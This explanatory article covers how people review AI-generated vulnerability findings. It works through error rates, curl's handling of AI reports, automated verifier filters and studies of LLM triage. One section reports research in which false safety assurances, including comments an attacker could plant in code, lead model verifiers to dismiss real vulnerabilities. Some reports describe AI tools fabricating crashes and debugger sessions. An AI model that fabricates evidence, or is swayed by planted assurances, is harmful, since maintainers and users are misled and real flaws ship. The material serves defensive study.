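# Human review of AI-generated security findings: what to show analysts and how they should decide

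## The reviewer's decision and the two ways it can be wrong

In human review of AI-generated security findings, a person decides whether a flaw that an AI system has reported in a program's source code is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could use to do harm. A finding is one report about one piece of code, and the reviewer is the person who confirms or rejects it. Companies and volunteer projects have run automatic code scanners for decades. Older scanners mostly match code against fixed patterns, while newer ones use large language models, which produce an alarm, a written explanation of why the code is dangerous, and often a proposed fix.

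Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the Go programming language, argued in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that the reviewer is now the bottleneck, because anyone can run a model that turns up potential flaws, but working out which of them are real is still slow. In his October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a free tool and software library for transferring data over the internet, quoted the security vendor Contrast Security on a scan of a business application of 1.8 million lines. The scan cost $315 in model fees and produced 3,560 findings. Assuming 30 minutes of an engineer's time per finding, the review came to $128,000 before anyone had fixed anything. Half an hour would be too low for curl, where Stenberg put the work at hours to days per report.

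### What a finding contains

Formats differ from tool to tool, but most findings have the same parts. Here is an invented one, for a web shop's billing code.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| CWE type | CWE-89, SQL injection |
| Location | `billing/invoices.py`, line 43, function `find_invoice` |
| Explanation | The function joins the customer number from the web address into a database query. An attacker can add commands to the address and read other customers' invoices. |
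| Confidence | 0.85 |
| Severity | High |
| Suggested fix | Send the customer number to the database separately from the text of the query. |

The CWE type classifies the flaw using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of kinds of software weakness. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and SQL injection means that an outsider can insert commands into a query. The reviewer can start reading at the reported location, but whether the finding is correct often depends on the code that calls the function. The explanation is the model's written account of the flaw, and it may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

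Confidence and severity are easy to confuse. Confidence is the system's stated probability, or grade, that the finding is real, and severity is how much harm the flaw could do if it is real. A finding can reasonably have a confidence of 0.2 and the highest severity, and a reviewer may want to look at it before a minor finding that is almost certainly real.

Each field is a separate claim and can be wrong on its own. For example, a finding may give the right type but the wrong line, or include a useless fix for a real flaw. Many findings also come with a proof of concept, which is an input or test that triggers the vulnerability when the code runs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) described a batch of 45 findings that curl received in November 2026 from OSS Scanner, a service the AI company Anthropic uses to scan open-source projects. Every finding had its own report and reproducer,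 and many had a patch.

### Who decides, and which verdicts they can give

In a company, the reviewer is usually a security analyst, who knows how attacks work, or the developer who owns the code, who knows what the rest of the program does with the flagged line. In an open-source project, the maintainers do both jobs, often unpaid. They also tend to receive findings from outsiders who ran a model and forwarded the result. In slides for the FOSDEM conference in early 2026, Stenberg noted that many of the people who sent curl worthless reports believed they had a case. In those cases, someone had already read the finding and believed it before a maintainer saw it.

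The reviewer can reach one of four verdicts, and the invoice example could end in any of them. If a public web page passes the customer number to `find_invoice` unchanged, the reviewer confirms the finding. If line 43 already sends the number separately from the query, the finding is wrong and the reviewer rejects it. If the function does paste text into a query, but its only caller is a nightly job that supplies numbers from the shop's own records, no attacker can reach it. The code may still break on an odd value, so the reviewer marks it as a bug without security impact. If the reviewer cannot tell whether any public page leads to the function, they should ask for more evidence, such as a web request that returns somebody else's invoice.

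curl has turned these verdicts into labels. As Stenberg explained in a post of November 2026, a maintainer first tags a suspected vulnerability ASSESS. Once the team has made up its mind, the tag changes to LOW or MEDIUM for a confirmed vulnerability of that severity, or to NONE for what the team calls "just a bug". Since October 26, 2026 all of this happens in public, and only reports of severity HIGH or CRITICAL stay private. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team explains every rejection to the person who sent the report.

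When counting errors, we treat a finding as real if the vulnerability exists and matters in the deployed code. A bug without security impact therefore counts as a false finding, even if the developers welcome the report. Competent people can agree on every technical fact of a finding and still disagree about whether it matters, and therefore about the verdict. For example, curl's team uses the label "lower than LOW" for problems where the conditions for an attack are so contrived that no user is likely to meet them. One reporter disputed that grade for a flaw in how curl checks a website's certificate when the host name begins with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. He took the case to MITRE, which arbitrates disputes over CVEs, the numbered public entries for known vulnerabilities. MITRE first contacted curl in February 2026 and sided with it in June.

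### What each error costs

A false confirmation occurs when a reviewer accepts a false finding. Someone then writes a fix the code did not need, or did not need urgently, and someone else writes an advisory. Most of the resulting work can fall on people outside the project. Stenberg estimates that curl has around thirty billion installations, so each CVE sets off patching by security teams all over the world, and the curl project does not bear that burden. Occasionally the fix itself is harmful. One of the 45 findings of November 2026 reported curl's correct behaviour as a flaw, and the proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability the finding described.

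A false rejection is the dismissal of a real finding. The vulnerability stays in the product, where attackers may find it by running the same models as the defenders. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a flaw in which curl kept using freed memory after an interrupted upload. A malicious server could in principle exploit this to run its own code on the user's machine. Stenberg called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, though he considered a successful attack unlikely and a crash more probable. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If a reviewer tired of machine-written reports had dismissed this one, curl would have shipped with the flaw again.

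A false acceptance is also easier to discover than a false rejection, because a developer who tries to fix a nonexistent flaw has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. Nobody works on a rejected finding, so a false rejection goes unnoticed until someone else reports the same flaw or an attacker exploits it.

### How the share of real findings changes the outcome

How often a reviewer errs depends on the reviewer's skill and on the base rate, the share of findings in the queue that are real. Suppose a reviewer gets 1,000 findings and confirms 90% of the real ones and 15% of the false ones.

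If the queue holds 200 real findings and 800 false ones, the reviewer confirms 180 of the real findings and 120 of the false ones. Of these 300 confirmations, 60% are correct, and the reviewer dismisses 20 real vulnerabilities. If the queue holds 600 real findings and 400 false ones, the same reviewer, with the same error rates, confirms 540 real findings and 60 false ones. Now 90% of the confirmations are correct, but the reviewer dismisses 60 real vulnerabilities. The table also includes a queue with only 40 real findings.

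| Real findings in 1,000 | Confirmed: real | Confirmed: false | Confirmations that are right | Rejected: real | Rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 144 | 20% | 4 | 0.5% |
| 200 | 180 | 120 | 60% | 20 | 2.9% |
| 600 | 540 | 60 | 90% | 60 | 15% |

As AI systems improve and the share of real findings rises, the reviewer's confirmations become more trustworthy and the rejections less so. In the poorest queue one rejection in 200 is a mistake. In the richest it is about one in seven. A team that learned to dismiss findings quickly when most were worthless carries a habit that becomes steadily more dangerous, and nothing in its daily experience need alert it. (Filtering out false findings before anyone sees them has the same effect on the base rate.)

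The share of findings a team confirms is a poor estimate of the share that are real. In the table, the reviewer confirms 18%, 30% and 60% of the findings in the three queues, where 4%, 20% and 60% are real.

### Discrimination and acceptance tendency

Two reviewers can make the same number of mistakes for different reasons. One may be unable to tell real findings from false ones. Another may tell them apart well and simply say yes too readily. Signal-detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and later became a standard tool of psychology, separates the two. Let H be the share of real findings the reviewer confirms and F the share of false findings the reviewer confirms. Then

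d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28, and z(0.15) is about −1.04. For the reviewer above, d' is 1.28 + 1.04, or about 2.32, and c is −(1.28 − 1.04)/2, or about −0.12.

Each finding strikes the reviewer as more or less convincing. Real findings look more convincing than false ones on average, but the impressions of each kind vary around their average in a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The basic model assumes that the curves are equally wide. The reviewer's discrimination, d', is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. When d' is zero, the reviewer confirms real and false findings at the same rate. The reviewer confirms every finding that looks more convincing than some threshold. The acceptance tendency, c, is the position of that threshold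 measured from the midpoint between the peaks. It is negative when the reviewer leans towards confirming findings and positive when the reviewer leans towards rejecting them.

A stricter colleague might have the same d' of 2.32 but a c of 0.5. She confirms about 75% of real findings and 5% of false ones. In the queue with 200 real findings, she confirms 39 false ones and rejects 51 real ones, while the first reviewer confirms 120 false ones and rejects 20 real ones. She is equally good at telling real findings from false ones, but her stricter threshold trades one kind of error for the other.

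Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. If 200 of 1,000 findings are real, a reviewer who rejects all 1,000 without reading them is right 80% of the time.

The best line depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of error is. If p is the share of real findings and a false rejection is k times as bad as a false confirmation, the best line is at c = ln[(1 − p)/(p·k)] / d'. If both errors are equally bad and 600 of 1,000 findings are real, this gives about −0.17, so the reviewer with a c of −0.12 is almost exactly where he should be. With 200 real findings it gives 0.60. Moving there would cut his total mistakes from 140 to about 89, but he would reject 57 or 58 real vulnerabilities instead of 20. Few security teams would accept that, and a large k justifies their choice. At this base rate, a c of −0.12 is right for someone who thinks a missed vulnerability is about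 five times as bad as a needless fix. A reviewer who never adjusts his strictness to the queue will therefore be wrong for most queues.

### Overreliance and unwarranted distrust

Overreliance means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and unwarranted distrust means rejecting it when it is right. Every finding asserts that a vulnerability exists, so confirming a false finding counts as overreliance and rejecting a true one counts as unwarranted distrust. But this classification doesn't explain why the reviewer erred, since she might have misjudged the same code without the AI. To attribute the error to the AI's influence, an experimenter has to compare her verdict with the one she, or a similar reviewer, reaches on the same code without the AI's output.

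We can use H and F to distinguish the possible results of such a comparison. If a fluent explanation leads reviewers to confirm more real findings and correspondingly more false ones, c has fallen and d' has not changed. The explanation has made reviewers more willing to confirm any finding, whereas a useful one would raise d' by helping them tell real findings from false ones.

A reviewer can rely too much on the AI for a single field of a finding. OSS Scanner graded one of its 45 findings MEDIUM and the other 44 LOW. curl's team agreed that the MEDIUM finding was a vulnerability but lowered its severity to LOW. A reviewer who accepted the original grade without checking it would have been right to confirm the vulnerability but would have relied too much on the AI for its severity.

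Many people urge Stenberg to disregard AI-made reports altogether. In *ignore the slop* ("slop" is a common insult for worthless AI output), Stenberg (2026) replied that the reports are now typically accurate, though far too long, and that a real vulnerability endangers curl's users no matter who or what found it. Ignoring all AI-made reports would set both H and F to zero. The team would make no false confirmations, but it would falsely reject every AI-made report of a real vulnerability.

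### How curl's base rate moved

His answer would have been harder to defend a year earlier. curl offered a bug bounty, a cash reward of $500 for reporting a minor vulnerability and up to $10,000 for a critical one. LWN, a news site for Linux and free software, reported in February 2026 that Stenberg estimated one report in six had once turned out to be a real security flaw, and that the figure had dropped to one in 20 or 30. In his FOSDEM slides he put AI slop at 30 to 70% of submissions and added that the exact rate was hard to assess. In his October talk he went through one example, in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugger session showing it was invented. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, one of his weekly mailing-list letters, recorded twelve submissions in a week on HackerOne, the platform through which curl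 takes reports. The team confirmed none of them, although some good reports reached it by email.

curl ended the bounty on February 1, 2026. It moved its reports to the code-hosting site GitHub, found that unsatisfactory and returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. From then on the fabricated reports were practically gone. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities in April back at 15 to 16%, at or above the level of 2024, with reports coming in at about twice the rate of 2025. So the confirmed share had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or worse and then climbed back, and the recovery took a matter of weeks.

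Curl's figures cannot separate the effect of ending rewards from the effect of better tools, because both were at work in the same weeks. Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, that better tools were the main reason for the change, since maintainers of many other projects saw it too, including projects that do not use HackerOne. However, Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* reports that GitHub said in May 2026 that submissions without any real security impact were inundating its bounty team, and that it began to require a working proof of concept with each one. Google stopped taking submissions to its reward programme for open-source vulnerabilities on October 1, 2026, and will reconsider in early 2027. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* attributes that decision to a surge of invalid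 and irrelevant reports, many of them apparently AI-generated. GitHub and Google were paying for reports and curl no longer was, which fits the view that money attracts junk, though three organisations are a small sample. Whatever the cause, a base rate measured at one organisation cannot be assumed to hold at another, even in the same month.

Better reports did not reduce the curl team's work. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, recorded 18 new reports within 24 hours. Two years earlier, curl took two months to receive that many. The team refused all vulnerability reports in July so that it could rest. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 18, 2026*, reckoned that by mid-September curl had published 45 CVEs for the year and had at least 20 more waiting. The forecast in May had been 55 for all of 2026. In October, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*,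 described stretches of about ten new reports a day.

Some of the incoming reports are duplicates. Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, complained in May 2026 that the kernel's security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, has seen the same flaw reported several days in a row. Duplicates inflate every count of findings and take time to match up, but they can also give reviewers a second look at a flaw they wrongly rejected.

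The curl team still finds it difficult to distinguish bugs from vulnerabilities. In May 2026 it received a scan of its code by Anthropic's model Mythos that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, the team accepted only one as a vulnerability. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already spells out, and the fourth was just a bug. In September the security firm Aisle sent the team a batch of 160 issues. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 25, 2026*, noted that Aisle had explicitly labelled them as not being vulnerabilities, and curl's developers picked through them in whatever order they liked, with no deadline.

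Of the 45 findings in November, the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as bugs but not vulnerabilities, found that three were not even bugs, and rejected the one that had its subject backwards. The AI was right that something was wrong with the code in 41 cases (91%), but right that it had found a vulnerability, as it claimed each time, in five (11%). Bugs that weren't vulnerabilities made up 80% of these findings, compared with about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports earlier in the year.

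Stenberg observes that 11% is below curl's average for 2026. A sample of 45 is too small to rely on, since the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 23%. The team had also become stricter. It now marks as NONE some far-fetched problems that it would once have graded LOW, so part of any drop in the confirmed share may come from the stricter standard rather than from the findings. By Stenberg's count, the project had still confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November 17.

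## Filtering findings before a person reviews them

Maintainers had to read all 45 findings in curl's November batch to learn that 40 were not vulnerabilities. Several tools now try to remove such findings before anyone reads them. They use a verifier, an automated step that tries to refute each finding, often with a second call to a language model. A good verifier raises the share of real findings in the queue, but its mistakes are harder to notice than a reviewer's because nobody looks at the findings it discards.

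### How a verifier works

In the invented example of an SQL injection finding in the web shop's billing code, the verifier receives the finding, access to the rest of the program, and instructions to look for reasons the finding is wrong. It reads line 43 to check whether the function pastes text into the query. Then it traces the customer number back through every caller to check whether an outsider can choose it, looking for a safeguard such as a line that rejects anything except digits. If it finds a safeguard, it drops the finding.

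GitHub's Copilot code review, which looks for all kinds of bugs, works this way in its more expensive tiers. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes a case where one AI reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. An additional AI reviewer can open files outside the proposed change, and one of those files showed that the app already handled missing products, so Copilot had a reason to drop the warning.

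Copilot's cheapest tier uses a vote instead. Four AI reviewers read the change separately, and Copilot publishes a comment only if enough of them flag the same issue. The vote can therefore drop a real bug that only one reviewer noticed, and subtle vulnerabilities are probably the most likely to be dropped this way. GitHub estimated that the voting tier caught 57% of the issues in its tests, and that the middle tier, with three reviewers and a checker, caught 61%. The tiers differ in more than their filters, so the comparison doesn't show how many real issues the vote itself drops.

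A filter also merges duplicates. GitHub's AI scan suppresses findings that repeat an alert from CodeQL, GitHub's conventional scanner, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). Duplicates can make up a large part of the total. Anthropic keeps a public ledger for Project Glasswing, its programme for finding vulnerabilities with its most capable models. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries among the ledger's 7,349, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are true positives, and Garrity questioned how that figure treats duplicates. Removing only the withdrawn entries leaves 94.3% of the ledger, while removing the duplicates as well leaves 72%.

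Two findings in the same function can have different causes. If the filter merges them, a developer may fix one flaw and leave the other open.

Reproduction takes more work than any other check. The verifier builds the program in an isolated environment, runs the attack and watches for a crash or a leaked record. If the attack works, the fault almost certainly exists, though it may not matter in the deployed code. Failure is weaker evidence, because the test environment may lack a setting the attack needs, or the verifier may have carried out the attack badly. A pipeline that rejects every finding it can't reproduce will therefore throw out real vulnerabilities that are hard to trigger.

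### Claude Security and Elastic

Claude Security is Anthropic's service for scanning a company's own code. Its help page, *Use Claude Security*, describes a "multi-stage verification" in which Claude critically reviews its own findings before users see them. Claude works from a threat model, a written account of who can reach the software and which risks the company has accepted. Claude drafts the threat model from the code, and users can correct it. The threat model helps determine which findings appear, so an error in it can hide a whole group of them. For example, if it describes a service as internal and the company later opens that service to the public, the filter will rely on an outdated description.

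For each finding that passes verification, users see the lines of code Claude cites, the route an attacker would take, and Claude's reasons for thinking the flaw is real. Anthropic doesn't describe a similar record for findings that verification removed, or give an error rate for verification. A finding marked as fixed reopens automatically if Claude finds the problem again. A dismissed finding does not reappear in future scans, so a wrong dismissal stands until somebody reopens it. Two scans of the same code can also return different results. When a vulnerability is missing from the list, the scan may have overlooked it, the verifier may have removed it, or a colleague may have dismissed it.

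Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, built a filter for reports that outsiders send to its bug bounty. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* counts over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical one. HackerOne's own AI screens the reports first, and Elastic's system sees only those that pass. Claude then works through eight stages:

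1. It summarises what the reporter claims.
2. It assesses whether the behaviour is a security problem or a misunderstanding of the product.
3. It asks who the realistic attacker is, what access that person already has, and what the attack would add.
4. It checks whether the flaw affects a product and version that Elastic supports.
5. It scores the severity independently of the reporter.
6. It works out whether an automatic reproduction is possible.
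7. It recommends reproducing the flaw, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting it or asking for more information.
8. It re-examines its own analysis, for example for signs that the reporter's framing has swayed it.

A separate adversarial review then challenges every conclusion. The analysis rejects roughly 70% of reports. If it recommends reproducing the issue, a second machine sets up a copy of Elastic's software and follows the reporter's instructions. Those instructions could be an attack, so this machine cannot access the archive of reports and shuts down after 30 minutes.

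Much of the system's value comes from information specific to Elastic. Several functions in Elastic's software send requests to other servers because administrators tell them to. To an outsider this can look like server-side request forgery, an attack that tricks a server into sending requests. Elastic counts it as a vulnerability only if someone gets around a security control or triggers a request without the necessary rights. The system also requires stronger evidence for types of report that engineers have rarely accepted. This is a reasonable use of base rates, but if engineers dismissed real findings of some type in the past, the system will require stronger evidence for the next real one.

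Elastic reports that the system agreed with its engineers on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes, and that a typical report costs about $2 to process. It says a person still makes the final decision on every report. These are the company's own figures, from a post that also promotes Elastic Workflows, the product it used to build the system.

The system can agree with engineers and still be wrong, because both may dismiss the same real vulnerability. As with accuracy, a system that rejects everything also gets a high agreement rate when most reports are bad. The rate also doesn't show which way the disagreements went. At 85% agreement, the system and the engineers disagreed on about 115 of the 764 reports. Suppose the engineers had accepted a quarter of the reports, or 191. If the system had rejected 115 of those, it would have lost 60% of the accepted reports. If it had instead accepted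 115 that the engineers rejected, it would have lost none and only added to the reading. Elastic also tuned its triage rules against its full archive of over 3,300 reports. If the 764 came from that archive, the test overstates how well the system performs.

### People as the filter

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, had people check AI findings before sending them to maintainers. In their pilot of a system codenamed MDASH, they reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). According to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗*, 2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix, spending about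 two days on each project. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 vulnerabilities, and 14 of the fixes had reached a released version.

Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, the pilot dropped 95% of what the model produced. The 55 fixes suggest that the remaining reports were useful, but they don't show how many real vulnerabilities were dropped. A process like this deliberately drops some real ones. Peter Stöckli, a researcher at the Security Lab, explained in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026) that in the lab's own audits a researcher validates every report, decides whether it is worth sending, and generally leaves out lower-severity findings. Each report includes a proof of concept, and the researcher usually sends the report from their own account so that the maintainer has someone to ask. Stöckli says 95% of the lab's reports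 end in a fix.

This kind of filtering is slow. Help Net Security reports that in a study of networking software by the security company Forescout, automated analysis took about 10 hours, and testing and reviewing the resulting 312 candidates took about 80 more. The researchers confirmed 99 of them (unrelated to the pilot's 99 reports). Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities through Glasswing by October 8, 2026, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything. When people can check only about a fifth of the candidates, an automatic filter will often be the only check before a finding reaches the maintainer.

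### How well models filter scanner alerts

The best measurements of automatic filters come from studies of conventional scanners, whose alerts researchers can label as real or false in advance. Scanners raise many false alarms because they simplify what the program does. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a test program that stores an attacker's text in a table under one key and a harmless fixed text under another, then runs a command containing the harmless text. CodeQL and Semgrep, another widely used scanner, both raise an alarm because they detect that the attacker's text went into the table and that something came out, but don't track which key the program used. A person who reads the code can see that the attacker's text never reaches the command.

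Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested such filters on 433 alarms from the advertising software of the Chinese technology company Tencent. Tencent's developers and reviewers had judged 328 of the alarms false and 105 real. The alarms covered three kinds of programming error, which can be security flaws but often are not. In the strongest method, conventional analysis worked out the conditions under which the program could reach the flagged line, and a language model judged whether those conditions could all be true at once. Depending on the model, this method removed 94 to 98% of the false alarms, leaving about 7 to 20 of the 328.

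The headline result gives recall, the share of real bugs that the filter keeps, only as "high". The exact figure matters because the filter would discard about five of the 105 real bugs at 95% recall and about 16 at 85%. Most of the methods did worst on null-pointer errors, in which a program uses a memory address that points to nothing. These errors made up about 52% of the recorded warnings.

Across all the methods that Du and colleagues tested, checking an alarm cost at most 12 cents and took less than two minutes, while a developer needed 10 to 20 minutes. Tencent still has a second person examine any alarm that a developer marks as false, so that a real bug is less likely to be missed.

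Xiong and Zhang compared three agents, programs that let a model open files and work in several steps. Their main test was the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, of which 1,325 are safe. Four scanners together raised alarms on more than 92% of the safe programs (more than 1,200). The best combination of agent and model reduced that to 6.3% (about 83). The agents filtered injection alerts reliably, and the remaining false alarms were mostly about cryptography and security policy.

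The benchmark's programs are artificial, and models may have been trained on them. Xiong and Zhang therefore also used alerts from C and C++ projects newer than the model's training data. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, identified 36.4% of the false alarms from a single prompt and 95.5% as part of an agent. Most of the gain came from opening other files and working over several turns. DeepSeek Chat, however, did better without an agent.

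Aggressively removing false alarms can also remove real vulnerabilities, according to the paper. On the newer alerts, the agent's precision was also 95.5%. If precision here means the share of dismissed alerts that were false alarms, about one in 22 dismissals discarded a real vulnerability.

### False assurances

A verifier often works from other tools' output as well as the code. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested what happens when that output is wrong. The study used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable function and its developers' fixed version. For every risky operation, an analysis program wrote notes on which safety checks always run first and what the function does not guarantee. Eleven model configurations from four vendors then judged whether functions were vulnerable, in 16,572 audits.

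The researchers varied only the notes given to the model. In one condition, it got no notes. In three others, it got true notes about all operations, only those the fix had touched, or only the other operations. In the remaining two, the notes contained either a false assurance that the missing check was present or a false alarm that the check added by the fix was absent. For example, if a function copies data without checking its length, the false assurance would be that a length check comes first. The model was given the whole function, so it could have compared the notes with the code.

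True notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of three points to a gain of seven. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 points for the model deepseek-chat, and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models. False alarms never lowered accuracy significantly and often raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models' answers also contradicted false alarms far more often than false assurances.

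Liu and Gao then repeated the test on seven new models, with hypotheses fixed in advance in an internal record. False assurances again moved verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms did, by an average of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24).

A false assurance is the more dangerous error for a verifier, because an assurance is grounds for refuting a finding. If a note wrongly claims that the program already checks the input, the verifier has a reason to discard a real vulnerability. Such claims can come from code comments as well as analysis tools. Liu and Gao cite earlier work in which false safety claims in comments caused models to miss vulnerabilities, so an attacker who can contribute code could plant such comments.

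Prompt instructions did not reliably help. The best one presented assurances as claims to verify and gained 18 points on the first set of functions, but the gain did not replicate on new data. Adding a separate checking step worked better. A model checked each note against the code in a separate call, and the auditing model then saw which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points (p = 0.002) and did not lower it when the notes were true. With a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant, so the step is worth trying, but only one model has shown a clear benefit.

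Asking a model to reconsider its verdicts may not improve them. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs, deepseek-chat judged 10 correctly with plain step-by-step reasoning. When Liu and Gao gave it the tool's notes and asked it to revisit its verdicts in light of its concerns, it judged nine correctly. It changed seven verdicts, and five of those changes produced false alarms on fixed functions. The sample is tiny, and in all of these experiments the models saw one function at a time, whereas a commercial verifier can also read the surrounding code. Still, a vendor that says its tool's model reviews its own findings should be able to show that the review improves them.

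### The real findings that nobody sees

Suppose a scan produces 1,000 findings, of which 200 are real, and a filter drops 90% of the false findings and 8% of the real ones. It discards 720 false findings and 16 real ones, leaving 264 for the reviewer, of which 184 are real. The table shows the results of the review if the reviewer from the previous section still confirms 90% of real findings and 15% of false ones after filtering, and spends half an hour on each finding.

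| | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Findings to review | 1,000 | 264 |
| Share that are real | 20% | 70% |
| Hours of review | 500 | 132 |
| False findings confirmed | 120 | 12 |
| Real findings the reviewer rejects | 20 | 18 |
| Real findings discarded unseen | 0 | 16 |
| Real findings lost in total | 20 | 34 |

Many teams would accept this tradeoff. The filter saves 368 hours and prevents nearly all the false confirmations, and without it a team might never reach the end of the queue. But the number of lost vulnerabilities rises from 20 to 34, and the team can't see the increase. If it measures the reviewer's errors on the 264 findings in the queue, it will conclude that it misses 10% of real vulnerabilities when it actually misses 17%.

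To find out what the filter loses, someone has to review a random sample of the discards. Only about 2% of the 736 discards are real, so a small sample can easily miss them all. In a sample of 100, the chance of drawing none of the 16 real findings is

(720/736) × (719/735) × … × (621/637) ≈ 0.094

or about one in ten. A clean sample is weak evidence in any case. If the discards held 20 real findings, a sample of 100 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. Most samples of 100 will contain one or more. If the team finds two, its best estimate is about 15 among all 736, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to about 50.

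Checking 100 discards takes 50 hours, about a seventh of the time the filter saved. A team that doesn't have time for this after every scan can combine samples from several scans, as long as the filter and the kind of code stay much the same. It is best to mix the sampled discards into the ordinary queue without a label, since a reviewer who knows that the filter rejected a finding may just agree with the filter. Liu and Gao's results also suggest taking extra samples from the findings that the filter dropped because of a supposed safeguard. The team should count those separately, because including them would distort an estimate for all the discards.

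### What to show about discarded findings

The reviewer should be able to see that a filter has run and how much it removed. For the example above, a short notice over the queue would be enough:

> **There are 264 findings to review, and 736 were filtered out.** Of those filtered out, 430 had a safeguard in the code, 210 were in code an attacker cannot reach, and 96 could not be reproduced. In the last random check, 100 of the 736 were reviewed and 2 were real. Based on that check, an estimated 15 of the 736 are real (plausible range 2 to 50).

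Each number should open a list that shows each original finding next to the evidence against it. If the filter rejected a finding because a safeguard supposedly blocks the attack, the list should give the safeguard's file and line, so that the reviewer can check in a minute whether it exists and covers the attack. The reviewer should be able to return any finding to the queue. Failed reproductions need their own category because they are inconclusive. Findings removed as too minor also need their own category, because they may well be real. Duplicates are better attached to the finding they repeat, so that a reviewer can notice a wrong merge.

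The studies in this section tested models, not interfaces, so how reviewers would respond to such a notice is unknown. Some may reopen so many discards that the filter saves them little work, which is a reason to keep the lists closed by default. The count should always be visible, especially when the queue is empty, because "No findings" can mean either that the scan found nothing or that it found twelve possible vulnerabilities and the filter removed them all.

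## Showing the vulnerability type and the code location

A reviewer usually starts with a finding's vulnerability type and code location. The type determines which conditions must hold for the finding to be real, and the location is where to start checking them.

### What the reviewer learns from the type

A finding of a given CWE type is real only if the code meets all of that type's conditions. The table lists four common types.

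| CWE type | Conditions for a real finding | Where to check them |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | An outsider controls some text, the program makes it part of a database command, and nothing on the way makes it harmless. | The query and every route by which outside text can reach it |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | The program gives up a piece of memory and can still use it afterwards. | The line that frees the memory, each later use, and what can happen in between |
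| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | A piece of text in the code is a working password or key, and the wrong people can read it. | The text itself and the system it unlocks |
| Authorization bypass through a user-controlled key (CWE-639) | A user chooses which record to open, and the program never checks that the user may see it. | The code that handles the request, where the check should be |

A reviewer can reject a finding as soon as one condition fails, but has to check every condition before confirming it. A wrong vulnerability type can therefore lead a reviewer to reject a real flaw, and models sometimes name the wrong type. Suppose the web shop's query is safe, but the invoice page lets any customer open any other customer's invoice. If the tool labels this SQL injection, a reviewer will correctly find that the conditions for SQL injection fail, and may then reject the report even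 though the code leaks invoices. It's better to correct the type and keep the finding.

### Source, path, point of harm and place to fix

The relevant parts of the web shop could look like this:

```python
# shop/web.py
18  def invoice_page(request):
19      number = request.args["customer"]
20      return render(load_invoice(number))

# billing/service.py
 7  def load_invoice(number):
 8      number = number.strip()
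 9      return find_invoice(number)

# billing/invoices.py
42  def find_invoice(number):
43      return db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = " + number)
```

The source is where untrusted data enters the program. Here it is line 19 of `shop/web.py`, which reads the customer number from the web address. The number then passes through `load_invoice`, which only removes spaces at either end, to `find_invoice`. The point of harm, or sink, is line 43, where the program joins the number to a database command and runs the command.

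Line 43 is also the best place to fix the flaw, because sending the number separately there protects every caller of `find_invoice`, including pages added later. A check in `load_invoice` would stop this attack but not an attack through a new page that calls `find_invoice` directly.

A tool that highlights only line 43 leaves out code the analyst needs to judge the finding, because changes elsewhere in the program could make the finding false without altering that line. If line 8 were `number = str(int(number))`, Python would stop with an error at anything other than a whole number, and the finding would be false. It would also be false if the only caller were a nightly job that used numbers from the shop's own records.

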